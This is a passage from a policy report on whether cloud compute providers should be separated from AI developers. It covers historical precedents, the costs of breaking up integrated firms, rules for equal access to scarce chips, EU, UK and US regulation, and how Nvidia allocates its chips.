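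Ramzanali sets no minimum size, reasoning that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market. Without one, a small web host that rents out servers and also sells website-building software would probably have to split in two, even though it has nothing to do with advanced AI. A law based on this draft would therefore need a size threshold.

### How earlier separations fared

#### Railroads and coal

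In the early 1900s, a few railroads carried most of Pennsylvania's anthracite coal and also owned many of the mines. Independent mine owners complained about freight rates, which mattered much less to a railroad carrying its own coal. Congress responded in 1906 with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act, which forbade a railroad to carry across state lines anything it had produced or had an interest in, except timber and supplies for its own use.

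In 1909 the Supreme Court weakened the clause by ruling that a railroad could carry coal from a company in which it merely held shares. That year the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad set up a coal company, offered the shares to its own shareholders, and sold its coal to the new company at the mine. The court struck down this arrangement in 1915, partly because the contract barred the coal company from buying coal elsewhere. In 1936 the court let US Steel own both a railroad and the steel businesses that used it, because the clause did not cover a common parent. Congress repealed the clause in 1995.

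A similar clause for computing would have let Alphabet keep both its cloud and its AI laboratory by putting them into separate subsidiaries. There is little good evidence on whether the railroad clause lowered coal prices, and its loopholes would make any effect hard to measure.

#### Banking and other businesses

American law has confined national banks to banking since 1863. In 1956 Congress also limited the other businesses that a company could run if it owned two or more banks. Conglomerates avoided the limits by buying only one bank each, until Congress closed this gap in 1970. At that time, the law defined a bank as an institution that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. The retailer Sears and other companies bought banks that did only one of these things, so Congress changed the definition in 1987.

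The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banks from firms that sell new shares and bonds to investors. Regulators gradually relaxed it. In 1987 the Federal Reserve let a bank's affiliate earn up to 5% of its revenue from securities that banks themselves could not handle, and by 1996 the limit was 25%. Congress repealed the ban on affiliations between banks and securities firms in 1999.

Research has cast doubt on the original reason for the Glass-Steagall Act, that banks had sold bad securities to a trusting public. The economists Kroszner and Rajan reported in 1994 that securities sold by commercial banks in the 1920s had defaulted less often than similar ones sold by specialist investment banks. In 1997 they found that investors paid more for securities when a bank sold them through a separate affiliate than through an internal department. Banks therefore had a commercial reason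 to separate the two businesses voluntarily. Compute providers have less reason to do so, because no investor pays more or less for a provider's report on a training run.

#### The break-up of AT&T

AT&T once provided most American telephone service, local and long-distance, and made most of the equipment. Under a settlement with the government that took effect in 1984, it handed its local networks to seven regional companies. It kept its long-distance business, its factories and its research centre, Bell Labs. The regional companies had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms, and could not offer long-distance service or make equipment. In 1996 Congress created a process for them to enter the long-distance business. In 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

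Long-distance prices fell after the break-up, but competition may not have been the main cause. Taylor and Taylor (1993) argued that prices fell mainly because long-distance carriers paid lower fees to local networks. The evidence on productivity and innovation is more favourable to the break-up. Olley and Pakes (1996) found that productivity in telephone equipment manufacturing rose, largely because production moved to more productive factories. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found that American inventors' telecommunications patents increased by almost a fifth, driven by companies outside the old AT&T group.

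The AT&T case is the best historical support for the claim that separation encourages innovation. But AT&T had a near-monopoly over local lines, while AI developers can choose among several large clouds, so separating cloud businesses from AI development would probably bring a smaller gain.

### Splitting Google

Google owns businesses in all four layers. It designs TPUs, rents them out, trains the Gemini models and uses Gemini in Search and other products. The table shows one way to divide the company if chips stayed with the cloud business.

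| Part of the business | Owner after the split | Contract to replace internal supply |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their chips | new cloud company | Alphabet rents capacity for Gemini and its other products |
| TPU design | new cloud company | Alphabet helps to specify future chips and orders capacity in advance |
| Gemini and Google DeepMind | Alphabet | licences for any cloud allowed to resell Gemini |
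| Search, YouTube, Gmail and office software | Alphabet | Alphabet pays for hosting |
| Shares in Anthropic | Alphabet, or outside investors | none |

The split would greatly reduce how much a cloud company loses by reporting a training run honestly. Suppose that reporting a Gemini training run would take $40 billion off the value of the AI business and cost the cloud business $5 billion in rental profit. A company that owns both would lose $45 billion by reporting the run. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the simple formula used earlier for concealment requires a penalty of more than $450 billion to make reporting the less expensive choice. An independent cloud company would lose only $5 billion, so the required penalty would fall to $50 billion, which is still more than any court is likely to impose.

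The new cloud company would depend heavily on its former parent. If it earned $80 billion a year from Alphabet and the same amount from outside customers, outside sales would have to triple to $240 billion to reduce Alphabet's share of revenue from half to 25%. A ten-year contract with large minimum purchases would make the cloud company easier to finance, but could also give Alphabet first claim on the best chips. The 1915 railroad case is a useful precedent because the court considered the terms of the contract as well as who owned the shares. A separation law could similarly limit the length of the first contracts and require the cloud company to offer new capacity to everyone.

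Alphabet might prefer a different split, keeping enough data centres for Gemini and Search and spinning off only the machines it rents to others. Ramzanali's draft law would not cover the data centres Alphabet kept, because they would count as a private cloud. Anthropic would have a supplier that no longer competed with it, but the government would get no independent report on Gemini, because DeepMind would still train its models on Alphabet's own machines.

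Companies with spare capacity would have a similar choice. Under the draft, SpaceX would have to sell xAI or stop renting chips to Anthropic. It could well choose to stop, in which case an independent developer would lose capacity because of the law.

To close this gap, a government could require developers to do all training above a certain size on rented machines. Meta would then have to sell or spin off much of its large fleet, and developers could no longer build data centres to stop depending on the hyperscalers. Direct inspection, which Heim and colleagues recommend for developers with their own data centres, would be much less disruptive.

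### What integration is worth

The most serious objection to separation is that Google's chips and models may be better because the same company designs both. Researchers know which calculations future models will need, so chip designers can plan for them years ahead. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that the first TPU ran the company's AI models 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary processors and graphics chips. But those chips were made for more general use, so the comparison measures the value of specialisation more than that of common ownership.

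OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer can build a leading model without owning a cloud business. Ramzanali names them, along with Google, as the three leading developers of foundation models, and they own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic trains on Google's TPUs as a customer and has worked with Amazon's engineers on the design of Amazon's chips. These examples are weaker evidence that financial ties are unnecessary, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in their customers, partly to support such work.

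Economists also warn that two separate companies may each add a profit margin. For example, a cloud company might produce a unit of computing for $20 and sell it to a developer, which can sell 100 − *P* units of its service at a price of *P* dollars. Each unit of the service takes one unit of computing, and neither company has competitors. If one company owned both businesses, it would maximize its profit by selling 40 units at $60 each. As separate companies, the cloud company would charge the developer $60, and the developer would charge its customers $80 and sell only 20 units.

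Competition among clouds would reduce this effect, and so would a contract with a fixed fee and a low price per unit. Large AI contracts already include minimum payments that can work like a fixed fee. But Ramzanali's bill would make such contracts harder to write because its neutrality rules ban discounts for volume or committed spending.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Several American states have barred oil refiners from running petrol stations, and Vita, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, estimated in 2000 that these laws raised prices by about 2.6 cents a gallon. Mizutani and Uranishi (2013) found that separating tracks from train operations lowered costs on quiet railway networks in Europe and East Asia but raised them on busy ones, where close coordination matters more. Large AI training clusters are probably more like the busy networks.

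#### Access to capital

A separate cloud company might also find it harder to pay for new data centres, since it could not draw on profits from advertising or shopping. This objection is stronger for Google than for Amazon. Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies 66% of Amazon's profits, according to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, so an independent AWS could invest money that now supports other parts of Amazon. Google's cloud has long relied on its parent's profits from Search. On its own it would probably borrow more, and a bank-style supervisor would then have to worry about its debts.

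Ramzanali replies that separation could benefit shareholders. Investors often value a conglomerate at less than its parts would be worth separately. Berger and Ofek estimated this conglomerate discount at about 13% to 15% in a 1995 study of American companies, but later researchers attributed much of it to the kinds of companies that diversify. Some customers may also avoid a cloud that belongs to a competitor. But a higher share price would not replace tens of billions of dollars a year in cash from Search.

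#### Competition with China

Opponents can argue that a break-up would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Ramzanali argues instead that an uncompetitive cloud market weakens American AI, because cloud companies can favour their own products over better ones. Evidence from China is mixed. Alibaba designs chips, runs a large cloud and develops the Qwen models, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and has no comparable cloud business.

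The transition would almost certainly cause delays. AT&T, a single company in a fairly stable industry, had two years to carry out its settlement. Ramzanali's bill would give every cloud company 12 months, during the largest construction programme in the industry's history. A longer deadline would reduce the disruption but give companies more time to lobby for exemptions.

### Bills and proposals

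No legislature appears to be considering a bill that would separate cloud businesses from AI development. The closest proposal is a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, released on 1 October 2026. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, with structural separation modelled on that of national banks (Swenson, 2026, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*). Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Jayapal whether Amazon Web Services would have to choose between the two and divest one, she said it would.

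The framework would also ban cross-shareholdings and shared directors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Amazon would presumably have to sell its Anthropic shares even if it gave up its own models. But the framework does not define an AI company or explain how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. The railroad and banking laws failed repeatedly on such details. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, renewed every ten years, which would give politicians considerable power over individual firms.

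Jayapal got further in 2021, when the House Judiciary Committee approved her Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. Ramzanali thinks it would probably have covered the three big cloud providers, but Congress never passed it. Jayapal's party retakes Congress in January 2027, though President Trump could veto any bill.

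Some Republicans support separating businesses in other industries. In February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to stop companies from owning both health insurers and medical providers. The law firm Jones Day warns in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the bill's ambiguous wording could break up long-established health systems it was not meant to target. In technology, bipartisan efforts have focused on rules on conduct instead. In June 2026, Senators Charles Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on competition among online platforms, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

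## Equal treatment of customers who rent chips

Rules on conduct would let Google keep both its cloud and its AI laboratory, but would govern how the cloud treats the people who rent from it. Heim and colleagues wanted access to computing power to be equitable. For a customer asking a provider for chips, that could mean any of four things:

- **A duty to serve.** The provider must accept anyone who can pay and follows the rules, including a company that competes with it.
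- **Equal terms.** Customers who want the same chips for the same period get the same price and the same treatment in the queue.
- **Parity.** The provider treats outside customers as well as it treats its own AI teams.
- **Freedom to switch.** A customer can move its work elsewhere without heavy charges or technical obstacles.

A provider can meet one of these standards and fail another. If Amazon charged every outside customer the same high price but supplied chips at cost to the team that builds its Nova models, it would satisfy equal terms but fail parity. CoreWeave has no comparable in-house team, so parity would hardly affect it, but equal terms could matter a great deal to the small customers who share its data centres with Microsoft and OpenAI.

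### Evidence of rationing

Customers who get poor treatment can go elsewhere when chips are plentiful, but in a shortage the provider decides who goes without. On Microsoft's earnings call in January 2026, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that demand "continues to exceed our supply", according to MarketBeat. She said that Microsoft was balancing the needs of Azure, its cloud business, against those of its own AI products, its researchers and the replacement of old equipment. CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings* reports that she also advised analysts to read Azure's revenue forecast as a guide to how much capacity Microsoft would allocate to Azure.

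Hood said Azure's growth rate would have been "over 40", rather than the reported 39%, if it had received all the AI chips delivered in the previous two quarters, according to Converge Digest. Executives can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so her statement is good evidence that managers ration chips. But it is only weak evidence that outside customers get a bad deal, because she did not say how many chips each group received, and the gap between 39% and "over 40" could be small.

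Providers also ration by price. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips by about 15%, to roughly $40 an hour, or about $5 per chip per hour. Large developers negotiate their prices privately, so a start-up that pays the public rate cannot tell how much less those developers pay.

Good data on waiting times are scarcer still, because the large providers do not seem to publish any. In a 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers by Khandelwal and colleagues, two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five, and only about 10% had access to Nvidia's H100 chips. The survey was small, and it probably reflects tight budgets more than unfair treatment. A university that cannot afford $5 an hour needs a subsidy or a public computing centre, because a rule that OpenAI must pay the same price would not help it.

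### Four ways to divide 800 chips

Suppose a provider has 800 chips free next month. Its own AI teams want 600, one large outside developer wants 700, and ten outside start-ups want 30 each. The provider could serve its own teams first, or give everyone the same fraction of what they asked for. It could also fill the smallest requests and divide the remaining chips equally among everyone else, or hold an auction.

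| Method | In-house teams | Large developer | Each start-up | All outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house teams first | 600 | 140 | 6 | 200 |
| Proportional sharing | 300 | 350 | 15 | 500 |
| Smallest requests first | 250 | 250 | 30 | 550 |
| Auction | 100 | 700 | 0 | 700 |

Proportional sharing is the most obvious form of parity, since everyone gets half of what they request. But half may be useless to a start-up whose model needs 30 chips to run. Proportional sharing also rewards exaggeration. If the in-house teams asked for 1,200 chips instead of 600, they would get 436 instead of 300, and the outsiders' share would fall from 500 to 364. A provider can discourage outsiders from exaggerating by making them pay for whatever they request. The same charge would not deter its own teams, because the money would stay within the company.

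An auction has a similar weakness. In the table, the large developer bids $6 an hour for each chip, the in-house teams bid $4, which is what a chip is worth to them, and the start-ups bid $3. If every winner pays the highest losing bid, the price is $4 and the developer pays $2,800 an hour for its 700 chips. If the in-house teams bid $5.99 instead, the chips go to the same bidders, but the developer pays $4,193. If they bid $7, they take all 600 chips they wanted and leave the developer with 200. An auction is fair only if the provider's own bids cost it something or if it cannot bid.

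To judge any of these methods, a supervisor would need to see every request, in-house and external, as well as the final allocation. Each request should be recorded with its date, size, chip type and delivery date, along with the rule the provider used to choose between requests. The supervisor would also need to know which chips each group received, because 300 new chips on a fast network are worth much more than 300 old ones scattered across several sites. It could then compare how long each group waited and what share of its request the provider filled, which under the first method above was 100% for in-house teams and 20% for outsiders.

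Providers can reasonably object that they paid for the chips. A company that had to give up half its capacity whenever customers were waiting might build less, or move its best machines into data centres that it does not rent out. A milder parity rule would avoid some of this by requiring the provider to announce a year ahead how many chips it intended to rent out, and barring it from taking them back for its own teams during a shortage. That would stop the provider from suddenly favouring its own work over that of outside customers, but would not make it offer them many chips.

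### What a neutrality rule would change

A neutrality rule would legally require providers to serve customers and treat them equally. In *Breaking up Big Tech*, Singh (2020) called for "cloud neutrality" and for open and equitable access to the cloud as infrastructure. Ramzanali's essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* lists practices that such a rule should forbid, including discounts for committed spending, charges for taking data out, bundling of unrelated products and priority for a provider's own applications. He notes that American courts struck down an attempt to extend such rules from telephone lines to broadband.

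In *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, Manganelli (2026) suggests adapting two standards of equal treatment from telecommunications law. Under the stricter one, a network owner must supply competitors on the same terms as its own retail business, with the same prices, procedures and delivery times. Under the looser one, the terms need only be comparable. The looser standard is more realistic for AI chips, because no ordering system could give a new customer as much influence over future TPUs as Google's own researchers have.

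#### Published prices

The large clouds already publish prices for small orders. A neutrality rule could require them to publish the prices in large contracts too. A start-up could then see what OpenAI or Anthropic pays, but each provider could also see what its rivals charge. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the actual prices of ready-mixed concrete to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, and the economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded in 1997 that publication had probably helped the producers avoid undercutting one another. Three companies hold most of the cloud market, so it would be safer to have them file large contracts confidentially with a supervisor and publish only the general terms.

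#### Waiting lists

A provider would have to publish the criteria for its queue and apply them to every customer. First come, first served is simple, but it favours companies that can order years ahead. The criteria could allow exceptions, such as priority for a hospital whose system has failed, as long as the provider recorded each one.

#### Bundles

A provider might offer scarce chips only to customers who also buy its database or office software. A specialist such as CoreWeave could not match that offer, even if its chips were cheaper. A ban on tying chip access to other purchases would be fairly easy to enforce. Discounts on a customer's total spending are harder to judge, because they can have the same effect without any formal condition.

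#### Exit fees

Charges for moving data matter much less to a large AI developer than to an ordinary business. At an illustrative price of five cents a gigabyte, moving 10 petabytes of training data would cost $500,000, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment to Amazon.

### Should large customers pay less?

The best objection to equal prices is that large long-term customers cost less to serve. Suppose a chip costs its provider $2 an hour whether or not anyone uses it. If short-term customers rent it 70% of the time, the provider must earn $2.86 for each rented hour to break even. If one customer pays for every hour over several years, the provider breaks even at $2. The provider can also borrow more cheaply against a long contract and needs fewer sales staff.

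This justifies a discount of 30%, or somewhat more with the other savings included. If the provider charges start-ups $5 an hour, it would earn the same profit margin by charging the long-term customer $3.50. If that customer pays only $2.50, the extra $1 discount must have another explanation. The provider may have saved money in other ways, the customer may have had more bargaining power, or the provider may own part of the customer.

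In the United States, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts when sellers of goods can charge competing buyers different prices, but it allows differences that reflect the cost of making, selling or delivering the goods. The Act does not cover services, so it would probably not apply to rented chips.

Most of the savings in the example come from the length of the commitment, not its size. A start-up that promises to rent 30 chips for three years also keeps them busy. A reasonable neutrality rule would therefore require providers to offer the same discount for the same length of commitment, let small customers pool their orders, and allow a further discount for size only where the provider could show that larger orders saved it money. Ramzanali's ban on committed-spend discounts is simpler, but it would make customers who plan ahead pay for those who do not. It could also make new data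 centres harder to finance, since lenders rely on long contracts.

### The Digital Markets Act

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission made Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure the first cloud services subject to the European Union's Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and a gatekeeper that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover (Kirkwood, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, 2026).

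Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service met the usual threshold of 45 million monthly end users in the EU. The Commission can designate a service below the threshold after an investigation, and it opened two in November 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026), it preliminarily concluded that the two companies had led the market for nearly two decades, that many businesses depend on them and that proprietary features make leaving difficult. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (June 2026) also described their AI tools and partnerships as a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud.

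Only some of the Act's duties apply to cloud services. *Can Europe's Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?* (Tyagi, 2026) calls them "a very limited set". The table shows how the main duties might affect a developer that rents chips.

| Duty | Likely effect for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Not to use business customers' private data to compete with them | strong: Amazon could not use Anthropic's usage records to plan its own models |
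| Not to stop customers complaining to the authorities | useful: a confidentiality clause could not prevent a complaint about a broken law |
| Not to require a customer to sign up for another core service | partial: covers only services that the Commission has listed or that have enough users |
| Not to favour its own products in rankings | partial: could affect a marketplace for AI models, but not a queue for chips |
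| To let users take their data elsewhere | partial: moves the data, but does not supply chips at the new provider |
| Not to set disproportionate general conditions for termination | uncertain: may not reach individually negotiated contracts |
| To offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access | none: covers only app stores, search engines and social networks |

The ban on using customers' data is the most valuable of these rules for the system Heim and colleagues proposed, in which providers keep records on their customers' training runs. The Act's introductory recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, state that the ban covers data from customers' use of cloud services and applies to the whole company. It prohibits using the data to compete, so it should not stop a provider from reporting a dangerous training run to a government.

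The biggest gap, shown in the last row of the table, is that no duty clearly requires Amazon or Microsoft to accept a customer, charge similar customers the same price or divide scarce chips fairly between customers and their own teams. Manganelli argues that the Commission could fill this gap by interpreting Article 6(6) broadly. The article forbids a gatekeeper to restrict users' ability to switch between applications and services that they reach through its platform, and in Manganelli's view it could require equal treatment of all the businesses that build on a cloud. This is a bold reading, because the article is about switching and does not mention prices or supply. The recitals also state that price reductions are not a prohibited barrier to switching, which would help a provider defend its committed-spend discounts. Manganelli's alternative, an amendment extending the fair-access duty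 to cloud services, would be slower but much more secure.

The Commission may yet propose something of the kind. A third investigation, into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing, is still open. Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court, and Microsoft has complained that the Commission left out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Amazon may have a serious case. Manganelli warned before the decision that the Act was written for platforms that connect two groups of users, such as app stores, whereas a cloud company mostly sells computing power to businesses that use it to make their own products.

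Microsoft has a point about Google too. Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations* reports that, when the investigations opened, a Commission spokesman said Google was "playing a less important role for now". That may be true of cloud services in general, but in AI Google is both Anthropic's supplier and its rival, so it has more opportunities than most providers to misuse a customer's data.

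A separate law, the EU's Data Act, covers cloud providers of every size and will ban charges for switching providers from 12 January 2027. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) distinguishes this deadline from the one for gatekeepers. The Act's definition of switching charges excludes penalties for ending a contract early, so a developer could move its data free of charge and still owe billions in minimum purchases. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* objects that Amazon and Microsoft must now follow two laws with different rules on portability, deadlines and enforcement, and that the uncertainty could discourage investment in European data centres. The overlap complicates switching, but neither law governs how providers divide scarce chips among customers.

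### Britain's cloud investigation

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that competition was not working well and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It blamed charges for moving data and technical differences between clouds. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms harmed rivals by making some Microsoft software more expensive to run on their clouds. It did not find that committed-spend discounts were harming competition. This is a reason for caution about banning these discounts, although the authority studied the whole cloud market, not the scarcest AI chips.

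The investigation imposed no duties, but it recommended that the authority consider in early 2026 whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" under a 2024 British law. That law would suit the problem better than the DMA, because the authority can write rules for each designated company. These rules can require fair and reasonable terms, and forbid the company from discriminating between users or favouring its own products. In principle, the authority could require Microsoft to show how it divides its chips between Azure customers and Copilot.

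### California's abandoned price list

The first version of California's Senate Bill 1047, in February 2024, would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule for access at a given quality and quantity. It would also have prohibited unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or granting access. Operators could still have offered free or cheaper access to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers.

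The clause would have applied only to computing clusters, which the bill defined as capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16-bit precision. Very few clusters were that large in 2024, so a start-up renting 30 chips would usually have got them from a smaller one that the clause would not have covered. The clause would also have allowed large volume discounts, because it required a uniform price only for a given quantity.

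Lawmakers removed the pricing duty before they passed the bill that August, but they kept a duty to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Their reasons for removing the pricing duty are unclear. It may have been an easy concession, since the bill was about preventing catastrophic harm and uniform prices do little for that. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons, mainly that it singled out the largest models without regard to how people used them.

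### Refusing dangerous customers

A duty to serve everyone seems to conflict with the provider's role as an enforcer. Cloud companies now have wide discretion over whom they serve. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice because it judged that Parler was failing to remove violent posts. A court declined to order Amazon to restore the service. A provider could use the same discretion against a rival developer and call it a safety decision.

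European banking law shows how to combine a duty to serve customers with a duty to refuse some of them. Anyone legally resident in the EU has the right to a basic bank account, but a bank must refuse to open one if doing so would break the rules against money laundering. The bank must normally give the customer the specific reason in writing and explain how to complain, but it can withhold the reason if disclosure would endanger national security or undermine those rules.

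Compute providers could work the same way. The regulator would publish the grounds for refusal, such as a false identity, an undeclared training run above the legal threshold or a failure to meet security standards. A provider that refused a customer would tell them which ground it relied on and send the evidence to the regulator. The customer could appeal to the regulator, which might have ten working days to decide. A large training run would stay suspended during the appeal, because letting a dangerous run continue could do more harm than a short delay. But a customer whose finished model supports a hospital should keep enough chips to run it, unless the model itself is dangerous.

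An appeal protects small developers less than large ones. A start-up that loses its chips for ten days may miss a deadline and run out of money, even if it wins the appeal. Compensation for unjustified refusals would help, but a provider that risked paying it might hesitate to suspend a dangerous customer. The law could limit compensation to refusals made in bad faith or without evidence.

A provider's published grounds for suspending customers also need to apply to its own teams. If Google suspended Anthropic for an undeclared training run but overlooked a similar run by DeepMind, the treatment would be unequal even if the suspension was justified. The regulator would have to compare how often the provider examines and reports its own teams and its customers, as well as how long each group waits for chips.

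## Dividing scarce chips among providers, researchers and countries

A compute provider that wants to treat every customer fairly may have too few chips to do so, because it depends on a chipmaker for its supply. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that providers rent out. It decides which providers get them, how many and how soon, within the limits of competition law and export controls.

### From factory to data centre

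TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia gets fast memory mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A step called advanced packaging then joins the processors and memory into one unit. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging can delay the finished chips. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's capacity for the main type of advanced packaging in 2026. Belfield (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, counted only three companies able to manufacture advanced chips, and estimated that a new factory costs around $10 billion and takes several years to build. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so they don't have to wait for Nvidia to supply those, but they still compete for TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

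Nvidia must order from its suppliers long before it knows what it will sell, and in October 2025 it had committed about $50 billion to them. It therefore has good reason to prefer buyers who can also commit early, and these tend to be rich. If a new provider wants 10,000 chips at $35,000 each and must pay a quarter in advance, it needs $87.5 million perhaps a year before it collects any rent on them. Microsoft can pay that from its cash, but the new provider has to borrow it from lenders who will want to see a signed customer contract first.

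The buyer also needs a building with enough electricity. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready. This is sensible because it keeps chips from sitting idle, but it leaves Nvidia a lot of discretion that outsiders cannot check. Buyers evidently think persuasion helps. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Huang to dinner and begged him for chips.

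Nvidia also owns shares in some of its buyers, including CoreWeave. It has a strategic reason to favour such specialist cloud providers, because the hyperscalers design chips that compete with its own. This favouritism has probably made the cloud market more competitive, but it does not benefit small providers that Nvidia does not back.

### Competition inquiries into Nvidia

The US Justice Department has investigated Nvidia for years. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported in October that the investigation was continuing. Press accounts from 2024 said officials were asking whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from its rivals. A chipmaker could penalise such customers by making them wait longer for chips. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the department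 is also reviewing Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, because the deal could give Nvidia control of an important distribution point.

French officials raided Nvidia's offices in 2023, and France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its inquiry was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Neither the French nor the American authorities appear to have published a finding on how Nvidia allocates chips.

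China has gone further, partly for political reasons. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's regulator made it promise to keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law, but gave few details. By then American export rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there, so it could not fully satisfy both governments.

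Belfield argues that regulators can police access to computing more easily than access to data or talent, because they can count chips. They could count Nvidia's deliveries, but it would be harder to tell whether a provider waited six months because Nvidia disliked it or because its site had no power. A workable rule might require a chipmaker to keep the same kind of queue records as a compute provider, add the reason for any delay, and report separately to a regulator on how it treats the providers it partly owns. It could also forbid the chipmaker to penalise anyone for buying elsewhere. A voluntary promise would probably not satisfy regulators. When Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm, it offered to keep Arm neutral towards Nvidia's competitors, but the European Commission considered the offer inadequate, and Nvidia eventually abandoned the deal.

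### Priority for American buyers

The most detailed American proposal on who should get chips first concerns nationality. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would apply whenever a company sought an export licence to sell advanced AI chips to a customer based in China or another "country of concern", or owned by a company based there. The seller would have to certify that:

- it had publicly offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days, and given preference to any who asked for some or all of them and took material steps to buy within another 15
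- it had no backlog of American orders for the same or a comparable chip, and could not foresee the export causing one in the next 12 months
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

Without the certificate, the government would have to refuse the licence.

Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 20,000 chips to a Chinese company. If an American university asked for 200 of them, it would get them, and Nvidia could export the rest. But if Microsoft asked for all 20,000, Nvidia could sell them to Microsoft and leave the university with none, because the bill bars officials from choosing among American buyers. The bill would therefore do little for small American buyers whose main competitors for chips are large American ones.

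In a shortage, the backlog test would matter more than the right to buy first, since a single overdue American order could block the export. The bill measures delay against "commercially standard" lead times, so if a one-year wait became standard across the industry, an American customer who had waited eleven months would not count as part of a backlog.

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act say that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American buyers. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, who argues that Nvidia has had more willing buyers than chips since 2022, so any chips it sold to China would otherwise have gone to other customers. This is persuasive as long as chip factories are running at full capacity. Nvidia replied that the bill addressed a problem that did not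 exist. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign buyers would offer less for chips, knowing that an American buyer could take them at the last minute. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* criticizes the bill for also covering older chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. That objection is weaker if the older chips use the same factories and memory as the new ones.

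The Act is not law. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop it from the annual defence bill in September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Congress left the Act out of the bill that December, after Huang had met President Trump and lawmakers (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*). The separate Senate bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

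A milder form of the same idea has been in force since 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US government will consider exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Its total exports of that chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The rule does not give American buyers a right to take the chips themselves. It has had little effect on the queue lately because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

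Faisal also reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three other chip bills to the new defence bill. One of them is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). As introduced, it would require the government to certify to Congress, before approving a sale, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans. It does not include a right of first refusal either.

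### Reserving capacity for researchers and small firms

A licence could require each large provider to set aside some of its chips for users who would otherwise get none. No government appears to require this of commercial AI clouds, but American broadcasting law contains two precedents.

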